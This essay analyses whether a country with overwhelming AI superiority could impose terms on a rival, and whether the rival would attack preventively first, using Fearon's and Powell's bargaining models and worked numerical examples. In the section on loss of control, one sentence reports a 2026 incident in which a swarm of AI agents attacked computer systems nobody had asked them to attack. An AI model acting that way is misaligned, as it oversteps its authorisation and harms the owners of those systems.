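# Could a Country with Overwhelming AI Superiority Dictate Terms, and Would Its Rivals Attack First?

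## The proposed offer and the objection to it

Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) and international politics expect AI to give one country, or one bloc of allies, enough economic and military power to set terms for other countries. In most versions of this scenario, the country ahead (the leader) is the United States and the country facing the terms (the rival) is China. The leader would offer the rival security and a share of the new wealth if the rival stopped competing for the most powerful AI systems and accepted rules on their use. Critics object that a government that sees such an offer coming may decide to attack while it still can. Most of the debate about AI has taken place since 2024, but the reasoning on both sides comes from older work on war and bargaining between states.

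### Aschenbrenner's deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence, by which he means AI systems much smarter than the best human scientists and running in enormous numbers, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. He puts the losses at 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

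He wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. An earlier treaty seems fanciful to him, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive edge within months. Under the deal, the United States would guarantee noninterference in its adversaries' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. His model is the nuclear order, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power. He gives the deal only a few sentences and doesn't specify what China would have to dismantle or who would inspect it.

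Aschenbrenner favours the offer partly to keep China from making "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI projects. He writes that, at least initially, the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous". In a note, he explains that there will be a limited window before somebody pulls irreversibly ahead. During that window, each side will have a strong reason to disable the other's superintelligence clusters, the data centres that run the systems, before the other side can use them to develop missile defences or drone swarms.

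Aschenbrenner's statement of the offer, the best known, already contains the objection to it, which exposes a timing problem he does not solve. He would make the offer when the outcome is clear, but the incentive to strike peaks earlier, while a strike could still change the outcome. China's leaders would watch the gap grow and act on their forecasts. The deal could prevent an attack only if they knew of it and believed in it during that earlier period, when, by Aschenbrenner's account, the United States has not yet won and China has no reason to concede.

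### Amodei's entente

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a slower and more collective version, which he called an entente. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries, and build a lead. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they did better by accepting the bargain than by holding out. The pressure would build over years without anyone having to name the day the race ended, and the rival could see where it was heading.

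In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China should not both have "a country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for the AI he expects within a few years. In that interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described two dangers of parity. If attack is easier than defence, either side could destroy everything. If nobody can tell whose AI would prevail, two governments may each feel 90 per cent sure of victory, which makes a fight much more likely. He expects a critical window in which AI gives one country or coalition a large national security advantage, followed by an open or tacit negotiation over the world order. He wants liberal democracy to enter that negotiation with "a strong hand". He said he did not want the leading side simply to declare itself in charge, because the other side is always catching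 up and complete control would be wrong anyway.

Patel pressed Amodei on a line in another of his essays, which said roughly that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Amodei answered that he had been exploring an interventionist view without necessarily endorsing it. He said that if a country committed itself to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments "would take a bunch of actions now that could lead to instability". Amodei, who proposed the entente, was thus raising the same objection that others had made to it. He did not rule out intervention, which he said might prove right or too extreme. He also said he hoped AI could dissolve authoritarian rule from within, for example by giving every citizen a personal model that defends them against surveillance. An official in Beijing who read the transcript could reasonably wonder whether the offer to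 share AI's benefits was itself a way to undermine the government.

The two proposals differ most in what happens to the rival's government. Aschenbrenner offers to leave it alone. Amodei's coalition, which he set out in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, places conditions on how its members govern. Members share chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another, but they must also reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Amodei writes that each country keeps full authority over its own affairs and that none has to join. But he wants to make staying outside "less and less attractive", and he compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. The Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of its instruments of rule to join Amodei's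 coalition, whereas Aschenbrenner's offer would guarantee its rule. That is a major difference for the party, even if the chips and medicines on offer are the same.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) adds to this position without withdrawing any of it. He now wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep pace, and in the third step of his plan, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wants any such agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that a breach would bring no existential military advantage. Possible agreements range from bans on particular dangerous uses of AI to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks a general slowdown in development would be much harder to agree on, since the incentive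 to cheat could be enormous.

China could sign agreements of that kind without conceding the race. But Amodei's larger strategy is still for the democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him, and he wants tighter restrictions on chips. *The Race to What?*, by the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026), gives his reason: if projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party were ahead, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Chinese planners can likewise infer that a democratic lead would put the democracies in a position to militarily dominate China.

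The Chinese state newspaper China Daily was hostile to the September plan. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* that the newspaper described the essay, and other American AI executives' support for it, as a response to Chinese competition and an attempt to blunt China's advance. It also noted that a safety framework without China would not be fully global. An editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if offered real terms, and this one also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. Still, the newspaper saw even this mild safety proposal as a bid for advantage.

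### Whether anyone would hold the power

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, criticized the entente in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that researchers are closer to building AI that surpasses humans than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose the race no matter who gets there first. This objection does not depend on how China reacts. He wanted governments to impose safety standards and companies to build narrower tools that people can control instead.

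If Tegmark is right, the leader never has the power its terms depend on. Bauschard makes a related point about Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, treats the same systems as obedient tools of states. Amodei himself cites some evidence for the worry about loss of control, a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

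Amodei had given a partial answer in February 2025, when Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked him how he reconciled his support for chip controls with the old warnings about racing. If the two countries are closely matched, he said, almost nothing will restrain either of them, because each has sound economic and military reasons to push on. But a country with a lead, he said, has time to stop and check its systems. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a two-year lead leaves time for safety work that would be impossible with a two-month lead.

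This answers Tegmark's point only if the leader uses its lead for safety work and that work succeeds. It also creates a problem for the offer, because every month the leader spends on caution is time in which the rival can catch up, and that weakens the terms the leader could hope to impose.

### Threats, promises and early attacks

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term *decisive strategic advantage* in discussions of AI. It means enough superiority for one state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. The coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 did not have this kind of advantage, since it could not have dictated terms to the Soviet Union and nobody expected its lead in guided weapons to last forever. Aschenbrenner expects an advantage that meets the full definition. Amodei, who says that the other side is always catching up, seems to expect a smaller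 one, which would give his coalition leverage but still leave it needing to negotiate.

Using such an advantage to obtain a settlement is *compellence*. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in *Arms and Influence* (1966) for threats that make another state do something, whereas deterrence uses threats to stop it from acting. He thought compellence was usually harder, because a state that gives in to it has to act, often publicly, while a deterred state can pretend that it never meant to act. China would have to halt AI projects, admit inspectors or surrender chips, and keep complying for years.

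A compellent threat needs an *assurance*, a promise that the target will not suffer the harm anyway if it complies. Without one, the target has no reason to give in, however frightening the threat. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference is an assurance. The American National Defense Strategy of 2026 nominally offers another by stating that the United States does not seek to "dominate", "strangle" or "humiliate" China. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* notes that the same document also calls for a "favorable balance of power" in the region.

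Its author also recalls a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese team concluded that the carrier was now better placed to launch combat operations and harder to hit. One exercise proves little about governments, but it illustrates how one side can interpret the other's reassurance as a threat.

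Writers on war also distinguish two kinds of early attack that everyday language blurs together. A country launches a *preemptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to attack, for example when it sees missiles being fuelled. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a later, unfavourable shift in power, even if the target has no plan to attack anyone. If Beijing ordered the sabotage of American data centres because it feared what they would make possible in three years, that would be a preventive attack. Most of the first strikes that worry Aschenbrenner are preventive.

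If the leader shows that it has no forces ready to strike, it removes the reason for preemption. The reason for prevention remains, because the rival worries about what the leader will be able to do later, when nobody can hold it to today's promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### What it means to be cut off

Both proposals depend on controlling the supply of computing power. Companies train and run advanced AI on large numbers of specialised chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A rival is cut off when it cannot obtain the chips, chip-making equipment or AI services it needs to catch up.

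Analysts disagree about how completely anyone could do this to China. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could reach parity by making adequate chips on older production lines, building power stations faster than the United States, and stealing the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. Saif Khan, a former American official who worked on the export controls, thinks controls could hold China back much more. In an interview with Schneider, *The Case for DUV Controls*, he presents a projection by his think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft. It suggests that if exports of chip-making tools stopped now, China could by the mid-2030s be making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States. "DUV" stands for deep ultraviolet, the light used by an older but still essential class of these machines. The think tank's research supports stricter controls, and its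 projection covers only chips, so applying it to military power requires further assumptions. For now China is only partly cut off. NDTV notes that Chinese companies can still rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Exclusion from the supply chain changes what the rival can expect from waiting. A country that is behind but catching up has good reason to be patient, because it will be stronger next year. If it cannot buy the equipment, or copy it in time, the gap widens while it waits. Advocates of the controls count this as a benefit. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead partly to gain leverage in international negotiations, and Anthropic, presenting two scenarios for 2028, warns that the chance to "lock in that lead" may not last. If the United States does lock in its lead, China can no longer close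 the gap by peaceful means. The controls that give the leader more leverage in a negotiation therefore also make waiting useless to the rival, when waiting had been its best alternative to fighting or submitting.

### Three claims

The dispute over the offer contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- The leader could impose terms.
- The rival would accept them.
- Expecting such terms makes an earlier attack more attractive to the rival.

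"An offer they can't refuse" is a fair label for the first two together.

Whether the leader could impose terms depends on its military and economic capability, which being "ahead in AI" does not establish. Bauschard asks whether the leader's AI works outside benchmarks, whether the leader can deploy it at scale, whether it would defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether the lead will outlast the next model release. He adds that somebody has to mine the minerals and build the factories before AI-driven drones exist, and that China is strong in manufacturing. These points do not refute Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to supply the robots and factories as well, but they show how much has to happen between a better model and an enforceable demand.

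Aschenbrenner's own example shows that a country facing a superior force may still refuse its terms. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait despite a United Nations deadline and a technologically superior coalition assembled against it, and the coalition had to fight. A government may refuse, even when refusal would be disastrous, because it misjudges the balance of power, disbelieves the assurance, or expects to lose power at home if it gives way. The content of the terms therefore matters a great deal, and it is a weakness that neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei has written them down in any detail.

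The case for expecting an early attack is straightforward. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group attached to the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for leaving out the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and provoke a response.

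Both criticisms, though, apply to the race as a whole. China would face a growing American advantage whether or not anyone planned to offer it a deal, and that growth alone may give it a reason to attack. To show that the offer makes an attack more likely, a critic has to compare a rival that expects a deal with one that faces the same growing advantage but doesn't expect a deal. The offer could raise or lower the risk. A believable promise to leave the Chinese government in place would make waiting more attractive than it is now, while talk of ending autocracy would make it less attractive.

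In either case, the rival's decision depends on its forecast, which can be wrong. A government convinced that it is about to lose everything might go to war over an AI superiority that its opponent never achieves. A government that thinks AI's importance is exaggerated will do nothing. In 2024, Aschenbrenner still placed the day when the Chinese leadership "wakes up" to the technology in the future.

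## When a rival gains more by attacking than by waiting for terms

A government that expects to fall behind has to compare what it could gain from a war now with what it could keep by staying at peace. Political scientists usually make this comparison with the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting and negotiating as two ways of dividing the same disputed goods. The model is useful here because it separates the size of one state's advantage from how fast that advantage grows. A large, stable advantage makes the weaker state more willing to accept terms, while a fast-growing one can make it attack.

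### Why a settlement usually beats fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when both sides know beforehand that war will destroy things they value. Whatever division they expect a war to produce, they could agree on something close to it and keep what the war would have destroyed. Saying that a government went to war because it expected to gain more than it lost therefore explains little, unless one also explains why it couldn't get a similar gain by negotiating.

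In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that, and both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose one state would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it *c* and its opponent *d*, measured as shares of what is at stake. The first state should accept any share above *p* − *c*, and its opponent should concede any share below *p* + *d*. Fearon calls the space between those limits the bargaining range. Its width is *c* + *d*, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of settlements that both sides should prefer to fighting.

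The two sides do not have to be equal for this to hold. If the leader had a 95 per cent chance of winning the $100, a fight would be worth minus $15 to the rival, which should then accept almost any terms. In the model, a very unequal but stable balance of power leads to harsh settlements rather than wars, so people who expect the leader to dictate terms are right about this case.

Wars happen anyway, and Fearon traces those between rational governments to two main causes. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff or to hide them. Amodei's fear about two evenly matched AI powers is an example of this problem. If both governments in Fearon's example felt 90 per cent sure of victory, each would value the fight at $70 and demand at least that much, so no division of the $100 could satisfy both.

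The two governments can't always resolve the disagreement by talking. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, most Russian leaders were confident of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them so, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A state with a new AI-designed weapon would face the same difficulty, because its opponent might learn from a convincing demonstration how to defend against the weapon.

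The other cause is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when the two governments agree about who is stronger. In Fearon's terms, the clear lead that Amodei wants for the democracies would reduce the information problem, but acquiring that lead could create a commitment problem.

### Why a fast shift of power breaks the settlement

Fearon extends the model over time. One state's chance of winning a war rises after the first period and stays high. In each period, this rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts or fights. The declining state can foresee that, after the shift, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. The most the rising state can offer now is everything at stake in the present period. If that wouldn't make up for what the declining state is going to lose, the declining state attacks while it still has a reasonable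 chance of winning.

The leader in AI corresponds to the rising state in Fearon's model, and the rival to the declining state, although the rival may be growing richer in absolute terms. Fearon stresses that the rival attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects the leader to attack. This fits the AI case closely, since both Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect the leader to obtain its terms without a war. In Fearon's model, that expectation does not reassure the rival. The rival can also decide to attack without thinking the leader wicked, since each government understands the other's motives perfectly and both would like to avoid the costs of fighting.

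Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never meant to invade Germany or Austria-Hungary, it would have used its new strength to press harder in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders feared would destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He thinks the fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

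Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced the argument to a single comparison. Let *W* be what the rival could expect from a war now, after subtracting its costs. Let *N* be everything at stake before the shift and *L* everything at stake after it. Let *T* be what the leader could secure for itself by force after the shift. The leader can't credibly promise to live on less than *T*, because it will always be able to take that much. The rival therefore attacks if

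*W* > *N* + (*L* − *T*).

This condition does not depend on how much the leader fears being attacked today. The leader may be willing to concede a great deal to prevent a war, but it would have to make most of those concessions after the shift in power, when it no longer needed to.

Powell's condition also implies that even if only one state could have AI supremacy, that alone would not cause war. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage. The obstacle is that the loser would refuse to honour the draw, which is again a commitment problem.

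Fearon finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks. A state that keeps negotiating when it could strike gives the other side the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. In his model, if war destroyed a fifth of what was at stake, sufficiently patient states could not reach a stable settlement if striking first, rather than second, raised a state's chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage ever causes a war on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

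The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to the years before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that the commitment problem is likely to be the more dangerous one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain that AI could make this problem unusually severe, because a sum of money or a loss of reputation that would restrain the United States today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and less exposed to outside pressure.

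### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the total value in dispute between the leader and the rival is 1, with 0.1 falling in the present, before the shift in power, and 0.9 falling later. This roughly matches the view of people who expect superintelligence, who think most of the wealth and power is still to come.

If the rival attacks now, it has a 40 per cent chance of getting everything but loses 0.15 by fighting, so attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. If it waits, it gets at most all of the present value, 0.1. After that, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage and doesn't need to leave the rival anything, because the rival would gain nothing from a later war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.1, so the rival attacks.

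An attack leaves both sides worse off than some peaceful divisions would. If the leader also lost 0.15 in the war, it would be left with 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. Both sides would therefore do better under any peaceful division that gave the rival between 0.25 and 0.55 of the total. But the leader cannot deliver such a division, because it can hand over only 0.1 before its promises stop binding it.

The assumptions already favor peace, because no American government would hand China all of the present value, and the current chip controls withhold part of it. The next step is to change the numbers one at a time.

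| What changes | Condition for waiting | The rival waits if |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is sure of some share of the later value | 0.1 + 0.9 × share ≥ 0.25 | the share is at least 0.167 |
| War costs the rival more | 0.4 − cost ≤ 0.1 | the cost is at least 0.30 |
| The shift may not happen | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 × (1 − chance of shift) ≥ 0.25 | the chance is one third or less |
| The shift comes more slowly | value before the shift ≥ 0.25 | at least a quarter of the total falls before it |

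A sixth of the later value is enough to keep the peace if the rival is certain to get it, and the leader would still keep five sixths of a very large sum. Even without a promise, the leader would have to leave the rival something if the rival could still do it serious harm after the shift, for example with nuclear weapons that AI had not neutralised. In that case the rival might have no reason to attack.

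A higher cost of war, by contrast, makes attacking less attractive. At 0.30, twice the cost in the first version, the rival would not attack even if it expected to lose everything later. So a rival may stay at peace without trusting the leader at all. Nuclear retaliation could easily push the cost of a large attack above any such threshold, whereas the cost of secret sabotage might be very low.

The third line also assumes that if the shift never comes, the rival keeps its present strength and could still fight later. It would then gain 40 per cent of what remained but lose 15 per cent of it through fighting. The leader would therefore have to leave the rival about 25 per cent, which is where the 0.25 comes from.

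The speed of the shift matters because a slow one gives the rival more time to collect payments while it is still strong. The sudden leap that Aschenbrenner expects is close to the model's worst case. Amodei's slower entente allows more bargaining, though his coalition would withhold chips in the meantime.

### When nobody knows whether the shift is coming

Fearon and Powell set uncertainty aside to isolate the commitment problem. Real governments have to guess whether the shift will happen, how large it will be, and what the other side is doing about it.

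Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth that happens anyway. They find that peace prevails when everybody can see the investment, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. If the investment can be hidden, a state may be tempted to build the new capability secretly and present it as an accomplished fact. Its adversaries, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building anything. In 2003, for example, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

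Whether the deterrent threat is believable depends again on the size of the shift and the cost of war. In the worked example, a rival whose cost of war was 0.35 could threaten to attack, but the leader would know that the rival did better by waiting, so the leader could build openly. The threat can deter the leader only if the rival's cost is below 0.30 and the leader's government can halt the work in time.

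AI fits neither of the usual types well. Companies build it largely for profit, so abandoning it would mean sacrificing economic growth, which makes the shift in power harder to deter than an ordinary weapons programme. Satellites can spot data centres but cannot show what the models inside them are able to do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that existing measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A rival would therefore find it hard to tell whether a data centre was an ordinary commercial one or a threat to its independence.

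Doubt of this kind can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states estimate future shifts of power from past and present capabilities, rather than knowing them in advance. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in the earlier models. A government that keeps revising an uncertain forecast has a reason to wait for more information.

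Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt about American AI: whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A government that thought each was 60 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at about 22 per cent. That is below the one-third threshold in the worked example, so the rival waits.

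But the uncertainty may not last, and better information doesn't always make war less likely. In Powell's example, British leaders in the late 1930s made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and became readier to fight as they learned that nothing they could accept would satisfy him. A rival that now waits because it doubts the American lead could likewise decide to attack after a convincing demonstration of that lead. This is a serious drawback of a plan like Aschenbrenner's, in which the leader makes its offer once its victory is clear, because the evidence that makes the offer persuasive would also remove the rival's reason for waiting.

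### What the offer adds

In the example, attacking is worth 0.15 more to the rival than waiting before anyone has offered it terms. The power shift causes this gap. An offer can then raise or lower the value of waiting, depending on what the terms contain and how far the rival believes them.

Suppose the leader promises the rival 0.2 of the later value. If the leader is certain to keep its word, the promise is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and raises the value of waiting to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 from attacking. But the leader might break its promise and leave the rival with nothing, so the promise prevents the attack only if the rival thinks the leader is at least five-in-six likely to keep it. If the rival thinks the chance is one in two, waiting is worth 0.19, and the rival still attacks even though the offer has removed more than half of its incentive to do so.

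Five in six is a lot of confidence to place in a future government that will have every opportunity to cheat. The required figure falls quickly, though, if the shift itself is in doubt. A rival that saw only an even chance of the shift would need to give the promise just a five-in-twelve chance of holding. This supports Patell and Guest's argument that the leader may not have to provide complete reassurance. It has to move the rival's estimate past a threshold, and the threshold depends on how much the rival already fears. (Ways of making promises more credible are a large subject of their own.)

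Suppose the rival's government values the terms at minus 0.2 of the later value, because they would end its rule. Without any offer, it expected nothing after the shift. With these terms it expects a loss, and the value of waiting falls to 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. The cost of war needed to hold it back rises from 0.30 to 0.48, and it attacks once it puts the chance of the shift above about 19 per cent, instead of one third. These figures assume that a government defeated in war would end up with nothing. If defeat also brought the loss of its rule, attacking would be less attractive, and the cost needed to hold it back would be about 0.37, still more than 0.30.

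The difference between Aschenbrenner's terms and Amodei's therefore matters for the risk of war. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference adds to the value of waiting, to the extent that Beijing believes it. Amodei's conditions for joining the coalition could have a negative value for the Chinese Communist Party, even if they made most Chinese citizens better off. If the party concluded that the coalition's pressure would eventually end its rule whether or not it joined, it would reason like the rival in the last calculation.

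The effect of an offer also depends on what the rival would have expected without it. If Beijing assumed that a dominant United States would lose interest in China and leave it a tenth of the later value, then an offer of a twentieth would make an attack more attractive, even though a twentieth is better than nothing.

A rival may also refuse the offer because AI projects and chips are sources of power, and giving them up would leave it less able to resist the next demand. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, when Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, probably to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

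Powell examined when such demands lead to war. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side can keep conceding without ever reaching a point where fighting is better. War becomes likely when a single concession shifts the balance a great deal. In his version of the model, if war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, a concession that raised the other side's chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points would make patient states fight. So a demand that China shut down its leading AI projects all at once would be more dangerous than a series of small limits. But small steps are slow and leave time for the secret cheating that Aschenbrenner fears.

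The leader could instead give up some of its growing strength. Fearon observes that a rising state may have an incentive to do this to avoid an attack. In earlier centuries, under balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Today, the leader could similarly let China have enough computing power to keep its later share above the threshold. Chips already delivered would reassure Beijing more than a promise of future wealth, since Beijing would not have to trust anyone to keep sending them. But they would also reduce the lead that the leader hoped to use to dictate terms.

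### Where the model stops

The example assumes that the rival knows its chances, but it is more likely to misjudge them, in either direction. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, and that one might enter a confrontation unaware that the other had already compromised its computer systems. Fearon also admits that leaders rarely seem to revise their estimates of an opponent's military strength during a crisis, although rational leaders should. A government could overestimate what its first strike would achieve and attack when it ought to wait.

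The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows why this matters by modeling a country where one faction holds power and has to share some of the proceeds with another. The country as a whole would be better off settling. But if winning a war makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in office, it may prefer a large share of a smaller total to the risk of losing power after a peaceful deal. In his model this becomes more likely as victory becomes more probable, as the losses from war shrink and as holding office becomes more valuable. A ruling party that expects the terms to end its rule would therefore judge war by its own prospects rather than the country's. Domestic politics can also restrain an attack, for instance if officers or business leaders have more to lose from the war than the country's leaders do.

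A third country complicates matters again, because a deal that satisfied China might not satisfy Russia, and a promise to one might take something from the other. Several rivals facing the same leader might each hope that another would suffer the losses from attacking, which would make an attack less likely. They might also attack together, which would have a better chance of succeeding. An example with only two countries can't show which effect would be stronger.

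In the example, waiting costs nothing, but real rivals would have to keep spending to avoid falling further behind. Powell describes a state that could deter its enemy indefinitely but finds the expense worse than the risk of a war to remove the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

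The example also assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise existing accounts of the commitment problem for explaining why fighting starts without properly explaining how it can give way to peace. This problem is especially serious for AI. Suppose the rival destroyed the leader's data centres and the leader could rebuild them in two years. The rival would face the same shift in power again, and the leader would now be angry and have less reason to be generous. The 40 per cent in the example therefore has to mean the chance of stopping the shift permanently, and the real figure could be far lower.

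By contrast, the option of an attack short of war gives the rival more reason to attack, because it costs so little. Suppose sabotage costs the rival 0.02 and has a one-in-five chance of preventing the shift. If it succeeds, the rival keeps a quarter of the later value. Sabotage is then worth 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.225 − 0.02 = 0.125, which is less than the 0.25 from war in the original example but more than the 0.1 from waiting. If the cost of war rose above 0.30, the rival would give up on war but still have a reason to sabotage, as long as the leader didn't respond by escalating.

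Even with these additions, the model could not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A government could use the thresholds in the example to work out which changes would make an attack more or less attractive to its rival, but not how close the rival already is to attacking.

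## Whether the rival could trust the leader's promises

In the worked example, a promised share of the future prevented an attack only if the rival thought the leader would very likely keep its word. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could create that confidence. The promise they examine is narrower than a share of the wealth. The United States would promise not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made that easy. They call this policy restraint. The leader could still bargain hard over trade or technology, but the rival would keep its independence.

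They argue that restraint would serve the United States' own interests. A war with China would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won, so keeping the ability to overthrow China's government may not be worth the risk of provoking one. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

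The promise would have to come from the American government, even though private companies build the most advanced systems. The government already buys AI from these companies for military use, and foreign officials may assume the ties are closer than they are. When Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

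### Power and intentions can both change

The power shift problem, as Patell and Guest call it, is a form of the commitment problem. A country that makes a promise today may later become too powerful for others to punish if it breaks that promise. The leader's past good conduct is also poor evidence that it will keep its word, because other countries could still punish it for behaving badly at the time.

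The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Models of signalling treat a state's "type", meaning what it wants, as fixed, and other states try to infer it from the state's behaviour. But real governments change through elections, and the people in them change their minds. A rival may also suspect that overwhelming power would itself make American leaders more aggressive, and no official has a record of handling that much power.

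Patell and Guest calculate how much drift in the leader's intentions the rival could tolerate. Let *c* be what the rival would lose in a war now, *V* what it would lose if the leader later destroyed its independence, and *p* the chance that a leader that is restrained today becomes aggressive by the time it has the advantage. The rival's expected loss is *pV* if it waits and *c* if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*.

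If losing its independence would be ten times as bad as fighting now, the rival attacks once it puts the chance of such a change above 10 per cent. If each new American administration had a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive, the risk over three administrations would be about 14 per cent, and the rival would attack even if it fully trusted the current administration. Like the worked example, the formula assumes that a war would stop the leader's rise for good.

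### Why an aggressive leader would pay for the same signals

A state can make promises it doesn't mean, so one that wants to be believed usually has to do something that requires a sacrifice. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification of these actions, known as costly signals, which sorts them by when the state makes the sacrifice and whether its later conduct changes how much it gives up.

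| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The leader pays nothing |
| Sunk cost | Now | None |
| Installment cost | Later, at once or in stages | None |
| Reducible cost | Now | The leader recovers the payment |

Sunk costs fail to demonstrate the leader's good faith. Patell and Guest show this with a game in which the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and the rival doesn't. The leader first decides how much to spend on a signal. The rival sees the spending and either attacks or waits. If it waits, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

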